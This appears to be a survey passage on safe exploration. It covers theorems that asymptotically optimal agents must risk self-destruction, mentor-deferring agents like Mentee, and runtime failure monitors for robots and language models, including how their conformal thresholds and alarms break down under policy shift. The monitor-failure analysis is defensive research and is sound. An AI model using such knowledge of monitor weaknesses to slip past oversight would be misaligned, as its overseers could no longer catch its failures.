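Shen and Dayan, in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, modelled the same 26 mice as planners that weigh possible benefit against possible harm. They classed 12 mice as brave, 5 as intermediate and 9 as timid. Their model has three main parts:

- A pool of curiosity reward drains while the mouse is at the object and refills while it is away. Confident approaches drain it faster.
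- The mouse believes a predator may notice it, with a risk that grows the longer it stays. Each visit without a predator lowers this belief.
- The mouse plans for CVaR, applied at every step, so a low $\alpha$ makes it give more weight to being caught.

The model reproduces many features of the mice's behaviour. Even timid mice kept returning, which the model explains by their curiosity refilling while they were away. The model typically describes brave mice as less averse to risk, with beliefs about danger that change easily, and timid mice as having a lower $\alpha$ and firmer, more pessimistic beliefs.

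How firmly a belief is held matters as much as its starting point. Suppose two mice both expect a 20% risk, but one holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on 5 observations and the other as if it rested on 100. After ten safe visits, the first mouse's expected risk falls to about 7%, while the second's falls only to about 18%.

The model's good fit does not show that mice calculate CVaR, because Shen and Dayan could not tell risk aversion from pessimistic beliefs in these data. A version with no risk aversion fitted equally well when beliefs about danger could differ between mice, whereas one in which only risk aversion differed could not reproduce the full range of behaviour. The researchers also fitted nine adjustable numbers per mouse to simplified summaries of its visits.

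For a single danger, CVaR divides the probability of harm by $\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1. A mouse that expects a 10% risk and has an $\alpha$ of 0.5 therefore acts like one that expects a 20% risk and is not risk-averse. The experiment had no predator, so both mice would stop being afraid after enough safe visits.

Some mice were given an object they already knew in an arena where they did not expect it. Their fitted $\alpha$ was higher than that of the brave mice that met a new object. Shen and Dayan say this is surprising if risk aversion is a stable trait, but they could not establish whether the difference was real, because beliefs can produce the same behavior as risk aversion.

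A longer experiment could separate the two explanations of timid mice. In the model by Akiti and colleagues, a mouse that stays away can remain afraid indefinitely, whereas Shen and Dayan predict that even the most timid mouse will eventually approach with confidence. To tell risk aversion from pessimism, the experiment would need a small danger that remains after learning. If the real risk were 10%, a pessimistic mouse would eventually learn that figure, while a risk-averse mouse would keep acting as if the risk were 20%.

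## Asking for help where a mistake cannot be undone

Most theory about exploration assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. This assumption usually takes the form of ergodicity, which means that an agent acting suitably can get from any state to any other with probability 1. In an ergodic house, a robot that falls down the stairs can always get back up undamaged. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, object that such a world contains no real danger. They note that an algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one designed for an ergodic world may fail catastrophically in the real world.

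Resetting the agent after each episode has the same effect as ergodicity, because it cancels the consequences of a fall. Some assumption of this kind is hard to avoid. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by trying cannot tell the two actions apart before it makes its only try.

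### Why an agent that must become optimal tries everything

One might ask only that an agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of this goal. Let $V^\pi_\nu(h_t)$ be the discounted future reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\nu$ after history $h_t$, scaled so that 1 is the maximum, and let $V^*_\nu(h_t)$ be the best value any policy could achieve from there. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

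$$V^*_\nu(h_t) - V^\pi_\nu(h_t) \to 0 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

An environment is computable if a program could calculate its probabilities to any precision. Weak asymptotic optimality compares the agent's expected future reward with the best achievable from its current position, and requires only that the average gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero. The agent can therefore keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough. Both the strong and weak versions permit disasters. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

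Cohen and colleagues prove that even this lenient goal is dangerous. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings the agent's value ever closer to the maximum of 1. Under this No Heaven assumption, a strongly optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the proof runs as follows:

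1. Suppose the robot keeps getting opportunities to drive over the top stair, but does so only a limited number of times.
2. Imagine a second world that matches the real one until the robot drives over the stair once more, and then pays the maximum reward forever. This world is computable too, so the robot must also become optimal there.
3. The robot never makes that extra attempt, so its experience is the same in both worlds and it behaves the same way in both.
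4. In the second world, every new opportunity is worth 1, while the robot's own value stays below 1 by some margin. The gap never closes, so the robot is not optimal there, which contradicts the starting assumption.
5. The robot must therefore drive over the stair again and again without end. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 0.004%.

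The robot can survive only if it stops getting opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that has lost every means of destroying itself has usually lost many other abilities. Losing access to a single hazard may be harmless, as when the owner puts a gate across the stairs. But the theorem covers every event, including burning down the house, so the owner would need a safeguard against each one.

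For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only opportunities that keep making up a fixed share of the agent's time. Such an agent may leave alone a hazard that comes up less and less often.

### Inq, a curious agent that meets the strong guarantee

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) had earlier designed Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Inq meets the strong guarantee as long as it does not become more and more farsighted. It starts by giving every computable environment some probability, and simpler ones more. It usually takes the action with the highest expected reward, but sometimes it follows an "expedition", a plan for the next few steps chosen to yield the most information about which environment it is in.

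The more Inq expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take the expedition's next step, up to a cap. One-step expeditions take up at most half of its steps, two-step ones a sixth, and three-step ones a twelfth. Inq decides at every step whether to continue, because committing to long expeditions would repeatedly lower its value.

Inq can gain only a finite amount of information, so its probability of exploring falls to zero, but it may never stop exploring. For example, an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ will explore about 7 times in its first 1,000 steps and 14 times in its first million, and it will never stop completely.

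Seeking information gain protects Inq from the noisy-TV problem but not from the stairs. An experiment can be both informative and deadly, and expected information gain has no term for the risk of death.

### Which agents escape the theorem

No real robot meets the theorem's conditions, because no program can be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter prove this for deterministic agents by using the agent's program to construct an environment that gives the maximum reward for any action the program would not take. Inq is not computable unless the designer greatly reduces the set of environments it considers. The theorem also doesn't limit the time before a fatal attempt, so an agent that met its conditions might wear out first.

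But an agent that doesn't meet the conditions can still be destroyed. Suppose a simple robot picks one of four moves at random 10% of the time, and three particular moves in a row take it over the edge. It has at least a 1 in 64,000 chance of making those moves at every opportunity, so it will eventually go over if the opportunities continue.

An agent that avoids trying everything has to give something up, and AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, gives up asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues show why with a simplified version that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or always gives 0. At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that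 it will ever give a reward drops to 1 in 103, and another attempt is worth at most about 0.455. The agent then stops trying it, even though it might have started giving 1 at step 101.

| Approach | Why the agent need not try everything | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising expected reward, like AIXI | Another trial may not be worth its expected cost | Better options that it judges unlikely |
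| Exploring from an initial safe policy | It tries only what it can show to be safe | Anything it can reach only by unsafe steps |
| Considering fewer environments | It rules out most imagined heavens | Any guarantee if the true environment is not among them |
| Leaving exploration to a mentor | Someone else chooses the risky actions | Options the mentor never demonstrates, unless it can infer them |

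The AIXI approach is only as safe as the agent's initial beliefs. If they make the stairwell look promising, the robot will go there.

### Mentee asks instead of trying

The alternative that Cohen and colleagues propose, called Mentee, also uses expected information gain, but as a reason to hand over control. It has a mentor, who may be a person or another agent that the designer trusts. At each step Mentee either lets the mentor choose the action or takes the action with the highest expected reward itself. The probability that it defers is

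$$\beta_t = \sum_{m}\sum_{k<m} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\min\Big\{1, \frac{\eta}{m} V_{m,k}\Big\}.$$

Here $V_{m,k}$ is the information Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain about how the world works and how the mentor behaves by following the mentor for $m$ steps. The parameter $\eta$ sets how readily Mentee defers to the mentor.

Asking for help lets one signal serve both curiosity and caution. A new room and a new stairwell may look equally informative, and Mentee may ask for help at both. The surprise signal does not measure harm, so the mentor supplies that judgement by driving into the room and around the stairwell.

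Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero, and that in the long run its value is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position. The proofs assume that Mentee does not become ever more farsighted and that its initial beliefs allow for the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Mentee may do better than the mentor, because it can combine what it has seen in ways the mentor never tried.

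Mentee was tested in a 10-by-10 grid where falling into a trap meant a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three exploring agents, Inq and two weakly optimal agents. The exploring agents kept exploring until they fell into traps, while Mentee deferred to its mentor on 6.7% of steps. A mentor that moves at random is easy to beat, so the comparison with the exploring agents is more informative.

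Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor's behavior, but its other actions may be less safe. Suppose Mentee has learned that the mentor always drives around the stairwell. Following the mentor will then teach it little about the stairs, so it has little reason to ask for help. If its model wrongly predicts a high reward beyond the top step, Mentee will drive there on its own. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this kind of failure. The guarantee about value does not rule it out, because after a crash Mentee only has to do as well as the mentor would from the same wrecked state.

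### Assuming the worst about anything new

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this weakness with an agent that plans for bad cases. The agent collects the most probable models of the world until they together hold, say, 95% of its belief, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. It tends to defer to the mentor when it estimates that the mentor would do clearly better than this worst case, and it always defers if every policy's worst case is zero.

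The safety proof nearly mirrors the proof about heaven. For any event that has never happened, such as a fall down the stairs, some model matches the true world until the event and then predicts zero reward forever. Past observations fit this model as well as they fit the truth. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the model in its collection, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers.

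With pessimism level $\beta$ (0.95 in the example), the probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w},$$

where $w$ is the initial probability of the true world and $c$ is how plausible the disaster model is by comparison. If $w$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 0.1, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.99999$. Nobody has to describe the event in advance, which makes this guarantee unusually broad. The agent also still matches the mentor in the long run and asks less and less often.

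But entering a harmless new room has no precedent either, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot would probably leave that to the mentor too. The proof also no longer covers an event once it has happened. The agent has to compare so many possible worlds that the calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models.

### How often the agent has to ask

Later work uses distances between situations instead of beliefs about whole worlds. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assigns each step a probability of avoiding catastrophe and scores the agent by the product of these probabilities. This is stricter than using their average, because an agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

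They first prove that asking for help is not enough by itself. In the worst case, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor is perfectly safe. Their example divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. The agent never asks about most sections, so it must guess in them, and the small risks from wrong guesses add up.

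A positive result needs further assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples.
- What the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. If the distance between two situations is $d$, borrowing the mentor's action from one for the other changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most $Ld$, for some constant $L$.
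- The agent can measure these distances.

Under these assumptions, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes each action. The agent then finds the nearest stored situation in which the mentor took that same action. If that situation is farther from the current one than a threshold $\varepsilon$, the agent asks the mentor for help, copies the mentor's action and stores the example. Otherwise it follows the proposal, so a wrong action adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk. The agent also asks occasionally at random to correct the learning algorithm.

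This rule can work at the hot stove, as can an alarm trained only on safe examples. The mentor may have driven past the stove many times, but it has never touched the stove. A proposal to touch it therefore has no nearby example, so the robot asks for help. A staircase is harder because $L$ would have to be very large at the top step, unless the robot's distance measure treats positions just before and just past the edge as far apart.

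Over $T$ steps, with each situation described by $n$ numbers, the 2024 algorithm's total shortfall in safety compared with the mentor shrinks roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$. The number of questions it asks grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$.

In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the approach to agents that must also earn reward, in a world with irreversible changes and no resets. They compare the agent with a mentor that starts from the same place but goes its own way, so a wrecked robot loses credit for everything the mentor goes on to achieve. The bounds on lost reward and on questions both grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. For a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, the growth rates correspond to these shares of steps with a question:

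| Numbers describing a situation | 2024 algorithm | 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

With ten numbers, the newer rate would reach 10% only after $10^{22}$ steps, because the agent has to cover the whole space of situations with examples, and that space grows exponentially with $n$. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting from recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions. They do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use, partly because it must measure distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector.

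### A mentor who is slow, costly or wrong

All these guarantees depend on the mentor answering before the agent acts. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers five metres if a reply takes ten seconds, so in practice it would have to stop while it waits.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent with no mentor that can always decline to act. Declining earns zero and teaches it nothing. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and similar situations give similar results. The agent starts out knowing one kind of situation where acting is worthwhile. It learns only within a trusted region around that kind of situation, and declines wherever the evidence already points to harm. If situations keep arriving at random from the same source, its average loss compared with the best choices shrinks to zero. No algorithm can guarantee this when every situation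 is extremely unfamiliar, because there is no safe place to start learning. The method also works only if doing nothing is safe, which is no longer true once a robot has begun to slip.

Questions take the mentor's time even when the answers are immediate. At one step per second, Mentee's rate of asking on 6.7% of steps would mean about 240 interruptions an hour. A designer using the distance rule can raise the threshold $\varepsilon$ to get fewer questions, but each mistake may then do more harm. Halving $\varepsilon$ halves the limit on added risk per mistake, but in three dimensions it can require eight times as many examples to cover the same space.

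A mentor's mistakes pass to the agent, because the agent is only guaranteed results close to the mentor's own. If the mentor is 99.9% safe per step, an agent that matches it perfectly still has a 63% chance of disaster within 1,000 steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to build an application if nobody can provide an almost always safe mentor for it. A mentor who is safe but unskilled is less of a problem. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy in which the agent eventually performs optimally as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

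The kind of help the agent asks for also matters. Cohen and Hutter warn that people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is too complicated for them to stumble into, yet fail to recognise it when an agent begins to carry it out. A person who takes control of the robot can therefore be a safer mentor than the same person watching an alarm and approving the robot's plans.

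## Setting an alarm on surprise and deciding what it triggers

A designer can also use surprise for curiosity and caution at different times. While the robot trains in a simulator or a padded room, it receives an exploration bonus for surprise. Before the robot enters a real house, the designer removes the bonus, stops the learning and connects surprise to an alarm. The bonus and the alarm can't cancel each other out because they never operate at the same time.

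Besides removing the bonus, the designer needs to give the alarm its own frozen predictor, trained only on good runs. The policy may also first need a period of training on the task reward alone. Without that training, a robot that learned from the bonus to seek novelty will keep doing so after the bonus is removed, and will keep setting off the alarm.

### How FIPER predicts a failure

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues turn random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues built for exploration, into a failure monitor called FIPER. The robots it monitors learned by imitating human demonstrations. A network takes camera images and generates a short sequence of movements, the robot carries out the first few, and the network generates a new sequence. The work shows that an exploration tool can serve as an alarm, but it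 doesn't test a full switch from bonus to alarm, because these robots were never trained with a curiosity bonus.

The researchers set up the monitor in five steps:

1. They let the robot perform its task and keep a small set of successful runs.
2. They train RND on those runs. Its input is the encoding that the robot's own policy computes from the images. Raw images worked much worse, and the researchers argue that RND then also reacts to visual details that don't matter for the task.
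3. They add up the RND error over a sliding window of recent steps, so that one odd image is less likely to cause an alarm than several in a row.
4. They compute a second score for how uncertain the policy is about its actions, and add that up over a window too.
5. FIPER predicts a failure when both sums exceed their thresholds.

For the second score, the policy generates between 30 and 256 alternative movement sequences from the same view. FIPER sorts the predicted positions of the robot's hand into small cells and computes the entropy of their distribution over the cells. Suppose the robot can pass a chair on either side. If half the alternatives fall in one cell on the left and half in one cell on the right, the entropy is 1 bit, however far apart the two routes are. If the alternatives are spread evenly over 16 neighbouring cells, the entropy is 4 bits. The variance could easily be higher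 in the first case, even though the robot has two clear plans there and no clear plan in the second.

The length of the window affects both how often the monitor raises false alarms and how late its alarms come. When Römer and colleagues judged each step by itself, their monitor flagged most of the successful runs. Adding up scores from the start of the run made alarms come much later, mostly because failed runs last longer and so build up higher totals.

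### Thresholds from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses scores from past cases to set a threshold with a known error rate for new cases of the same kind. In its simplest form here, the designer notes the highest score in each of $M$ successful runs, sorts these peaks from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at peak number

$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

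where $\delta$ is the acceptable rate of false alarms and the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 runs and a 10% limit, the threshold is the 46th peak. A new successful run from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the enlarged ranking. Only the top five places would cause an alarm, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 in 51, or 9.8%.

A stricter guarantee on false alarms needs more calibration runs. Limiting the false-alarm rate to 10% takes at least 9 runs, 5% takes at least 19, and 1% takes at least 99. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) had only five calibration runs on a real robot, so it reports no false-alarm rate for that robot.

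The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures, because the calibration set contains no failures. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) gives the same kind of guarantee for Sentinel, an earlier monitor that checks whether a robot's successive plans agree. Requiring two warnings, as FIPER does, preserves the guarantee because the two scores can't exceed their thresholds together more often than either one does.

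Römer and colleagues also tried a time-varying threshold, calculated separately for each step of the task. It is more sensitive because a score that would be normal late in a run can count as suspicious near the start. But each step adds another chance of a false alarm, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### What the alarm catches and what it costs

The researchers tested FIPER on five tasks. Simulated robots sorted blocks, stacked blocks and pushed a T-shaped object into place, with 50 successful runs for calibration on each task. Real robots folded a rope into a pretzel shape and pushed a chair under a table, with 10 calibration runs each. Accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, so random guessing would score 0.5. RND alone scored 0.67, the action score alone 0.74, and the two together 0.78.

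These figures look less reassuring when failures are rare. Suppose the household robot makes 1,000 runs, of which 50 would fail. The table applies the experiments' catch and clearance rates to those runs.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes cleared | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Constant | 59% | 87% | 30 | 124 |
| Both scores are high | Time-varying | 91% | 65% | 46 | 333 |
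| Either score is high | Time-varying | 100% | 5% | 50 | 903 |

With the time-varying threshold, requiring both warnings catches most failures, but only about one alarm in eight is real. Accepting either warning catches every failure, but only one alarm in 19 is real. Successes outnumber failures by 19 to 1 in this example, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than real ones.

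Despite its guarantee, the constant threshold gave false alarms on 13% of successful runs, above the 1% to 10% the researchers had aimed for. They point out that the guarantee covers only runs like those in the calibration set, while many test runs had altered objects or starting positions. They also trained RND and set its threshold on the same runs. RND errors tend to be lower on training data than on new data, which would make the threshold too low. A robot in a familiar house might therefore give fewer false alarms than the table shows.

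Whether an alarm is worthwhile depends on how bad a failure is compared with a false alarm. Using the unrounded rates, requiring both warnings gives about 7.3 false alarms for each failure caught. Sounding the alarm on either warning instead catches 4.5 more failures but raises 570 more false alarms, or about 127 for each extra failure caught. That might be acceptable if the failures are falls down the stairs, but hardly if they are dropped socks.

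Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, turn this comparison into a formula for robots that respond to an alarm by stopping and starting again. In simplified notation, the highest false-alarm rate worth accepting is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,S}{K},$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that would fail, $d$ is the share of failures caught, $S$ is the average saving from stopping such a run early, and $K$ is the cost of a false alarm. In their simulated tabletop tasks, even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately could afford false alarms on only 2.0–3.3% of successful runs. Standard measures of detection and timing favoured the real monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the monitors saved more than it cost. The calculation counts time and resets, not damage, so a robot near a stairwell could afford many more false alarms.

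### How much of the accuracy comes from waiting

A successful run ends when the robot finishes its task, while a failed one often continues until time runs out. An alarm based only on elapsed time can therefore look accurate. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EgoOddball* by replacing FIPER's scores with a step counter that had no access to cameras or actions. They calibrated it on the same successful runs.

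The counter matched or beat FIPER's accuracy on four of the five tasks. In the T-pushing task, where every failed run lasted the full 38 steps, it scored 0.971 against FIPER's 0.712. FIPER did clearly better only in block stacking, with 0.732 against the counter's 0.500. But waiting until the end can produce high accuracy, so Römer and colleagues had introduced a measure that gives less credit for later alarms. On that measure, the counter never did significantly better than FIPER and did clearly worse on two tasks.

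Li and colleagues also analyzed only the runs still in progress after a quarter of the maximum time, on which the counter can do no better than chance. On the four tasks with enough such runs, FIPER's accuracy ranged from 0.533 to 0.669. For a robot approaching a stairwell, these early figures matter more than the overall 0.78.

More recent monitors are designed to improve the signal itself. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) measures epistemic uncertainty and sets its threshold from 20 runs per task. Its accuracy on nine simulated tasks was 0.794, but its alarms came on average 47% of the way through the maximum run time.

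*PATCH* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) counts surprise only where it affects the robot's current plan. Its monitor projects the planned movement onto the camera image, predicts how the area along that path should change, and ignores changes caused by the robot's own arm. It raises an alarm only if the remaining error persists. When an unexpected obstacle stays in view, the monitor stores the predicted normal image in memory instead of the obstacle, so the obstacle does not gradually become part of what the monitor predicts.

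The test of PATCH used 400 short recordings of robot arms folding a towel and placing a cup on a rack. The monitor was supposed to ignore clutter beside the path and a hand passing through, but react to an obstacle that stayed in the way. Among the competing monitors that reduced everything to a single score, one modelled on FIPER did best, but it still gave many false alarms at brief obstructions. PATCH gave fewer while keeping a high detection rate. It would spare the household robot many alarms about new furniture along the walls, but a balloon in the robot's path could still set off the same alarm as a glass vase.

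### When the agent is still exploring

The ranking argument behind conformal prediction works only if new runs come from the same source as the calibration runs. An exploring robot violates this condition by design, because its policy changes as it learns and steers it toward places where its surprise is high. A threshold that lets nine in ten ordinary runs continue may then stop nearly all exploratory runs, including harmless ones, and so prevent the robot from collecting the data it was sent to find.

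Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, calibrated an error limit to hold for 90% of a model's predictions about a real robot arm. When they changed the mix of actions from mostly small movements to mostly large ones, which the model predicted less well, the limit held for only 55.0%. The model and the physics had not changed. If an alarm's scores shifted this much, a 10% false-alarm rate would become 45%.

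Reweighting the calibration data can correct this kind of shift. If the new policy makes a movement four times as often as the old one, each calibration example of that movement counts four times. This brought the figure back to about 91%, but the 500 weighted examples were only as informative as about 73 unweighted ones. Reweighting worked because the old policy had made all the same movements in different proportions. It can't help with a stairwell that doesn't appear in the calibration data.

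The designer can also alternate between learning and calibration. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) collects new data after each policy update, recalculates the threshold and adds a margin for the change expected from the next update. The margin is valid only if the designer can limit how much an update changes what happens around the robot. A household robot would have to pause its exploration for perhaps 50 successful runs after each update, and someone would have to check those runs, because otherwise one in which the robot narrowly missed the stairs could count as an example of good behaviour.

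The monitor can also keep learning. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* describes one that predicts failures from the activity inside the robot's policy network. In simulation, its false-alarm rate stayed near the target except when several kinds of change compounded. On one set of tasks, it raised the alarm in 48% of failing runs within the time the shortest successful run took, compared with 39% for a frozen monitor. A novelty alarm that keeps learning stops going off at the stairwell, whereas a monitor that learns to predict failure should predict it more confidently there, provided it learns which runs ended in a fall.

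Exploration and deployment can also run at the same time on separate copies of the robot. One copy explores in a simulator with a curiosity bonus and no alarm, while the robot in the house keeps a fixed policy and a calibrated alarm. The designer periodically transfers improvements to the house robot and recalibrates its alarm after each transfer.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more gradual way to transfer them. It uses records of a safe policy's actions and the harm they caused to limit how much more likely a new policy can make any action. With a limit of 5, an action that the safe policy takes 1% of the time has at most a 5% chance under the new one. The method raises the limit only as far as the records support, and keeps the expected harm below a level the user chooses.

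The guarantee applies from the first deployment and doesn't require a correct model of the world. In experiments on designing biological molecules, moderate limits even improved the results, because fewer trials went to designs that could not work. But the robot can never take an action that the safe policy never takes. It can only change how often it takes the actions the safe policy already uses. The experiments covered medical question answering and molecule design, not robots.

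A designer can also base the alarm on predicted cost and use surprise only as the bonus. The robot can then explore a harmless new room without interruption, and the alarm still works at the hot stove. Cost predictions may be wrong in unfamiliar places, so the alarm should use the highest plausible cost, as ActSafe does. A threshold on predicted cost also needs to be recalibrated when the robot's behaviour changes, if the designer wants a guaranteed false-alarm rate.

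### Choosing the response

The simplest response is to stop, provided that standing still is safe and the alarm comes early enough. Sentinel stops the robot when either of two detectors gives a warning. One quickly detects erratic movements, and the other uses a vision-language model to check from video whether the robot is making progress. The model averaged 14 seconds per response, so Agia and colleagues use it only for failures that are not urgent, such as a robot that has stalled.

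Falling back means switching to a safer behaviour, as Richter and Roy's robot does, or returning to an earlier position. *Rewind-IL* (2026) moves the robot back to a checkpoint from a successful demonstration, clears its stored plans and lets it try again. In *RoboRecover* (2026), which tested a single policy on one set of simulated tasks, moving back by 30 or 60 steps led to recovery in 54.5% of cases. Moving back can undo a bad grasp, but it can't repair an object the robot has broken.

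Such success rates can exaggerate the value of a fallback, because some robots would have recovered without it. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) found that its recovery system helped on one of four simulated tasks. Even on that task, the robot would have recovered in about two-thirds of the apparent rescues if the original policy had kept running.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues avoid this problem by saving the state of a simulated robot, then trying different responses from the same point. One policy failed 66 times in their altered tasks. In 14 of those failures, carrying on from at least one point would probably have worked. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm freezes, lets go and pulls back, raised that number to 34. Under other conditions the same script made recovery less likely, so a designer has to test the response as well as the alarm.

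A safety filter leaves the robot in control and replaces only actions that look dangerous. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built one that imagines the future in a learned world model. It gives each imagined situation a safety margin:

$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell,\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

Here $\ell$ is negative in situations that a classifier recognises as failures, $u$ is the epistemic uncertainty from an ensemble, $\epsilon$ is a threshold from conformal prediction, and $\kappa$ is a scaling constant. The margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$, which means the model is too uncertain to trust. Before each action, the filter estimates whether the robot could still keep the margin positive afterwards. If not, a fallback policy chooses the action.

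The filter can stop the household robot from touching the stove if the training data include burns. It can also stop the robot from driving into a new stairwell, but it would keep the robot out of a harmless new room too.

In one test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, 41% of runs failed without a filter, 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty, and 20% with the full filter. The full filter replaced about 38% of the robot's actions, and 8% of runs timed out. When Seo and colleagues included chance as well as ignorance in the uncertainty measure, failures fell to 18%, but timeouts rose to 28%.

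The threshold limits only how often the filter mistakes familiar situations for unfamiliar ones. Seo and colleagues do not claim the whole filter prevents every failure. They suggest using the same uncertainty as an exploration reward to collect better data for the world model. Doing this would require recalibrating the filter after each round of exploration.

The robot can also call a person, as Mentee does, but how practical that is depends on the base rates. If a person needs two minutes to check each alarm, the 379 alarms per 1,000 runs from FIPER's rule requiring both warnings would take more than 12 hours to check, and the 953 from the rule accepting either warning would take almost 32 hours.

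Zhou and colleagues therefore call a person only when the robots can't clear an obstacle themselves. When PATCH detects an obstacle, the robot first stops and keeps its grip on whatever it is carrying. It then clears the obstacle if it can, or leaves the job to another robot that can reach it. Once the path has stayed clear for a set number of camera frames, the robot resumes its original task, so a false alarm usually causes a short pause instead of a complete restart.

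## Rewarding and flagging uncertainty in language models

Developers of language models also use surprise in both ways. During training, some reward a model for answers to which it assigns low probability, so that it keeps trying new lines of reasoning. Once people are using the model, the same uncertainty can warn them that an answer may be wrong. It doesn't flag false answers that the model gives with confidence, just as surprise doesn't warn of a familiar hot stove.

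### Three measures of surprise

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Perplexity summarises how improbable the model finds a whole text. For an answer $o$ of $T$ tokens to a question $q$, *CDE* uses the logarithm of perplexity:

$$B(q,o) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. If every token had a probability of 0.5, $B$ would be 0.69 and the perplexity 2, as if the model chose between two equally likely tokens at every step. Perplexity takes almost no computation, but it also rises when a correct answer is oddly worded.

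Another measure of uncertainty is disagreement between value estimates. Some training algorithms include a critic, which estimates how much reward a partly written answer will earn. *CDE* trains several critics on different samples of the data and measures their disagreement by the standard deviation of their estimates. This is ensemble disagreement about future reward rather than about the next observation.

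Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of error detectors, describes the procedure. The model writes $K$ answers, and a second model puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls in cluster $k$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

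Ten answers that name the same city in different words have an entropy of 0, because the measure ignores wording. If five answers name one city, three name another and two name a third, the entropy is 1.03. The measure requires several complete answers to each question.

### Paying a model for improbable answers

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer to a problem, such as a maths question. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question. Training makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Models trained this way tend to settle early on a few lines of reasoning.

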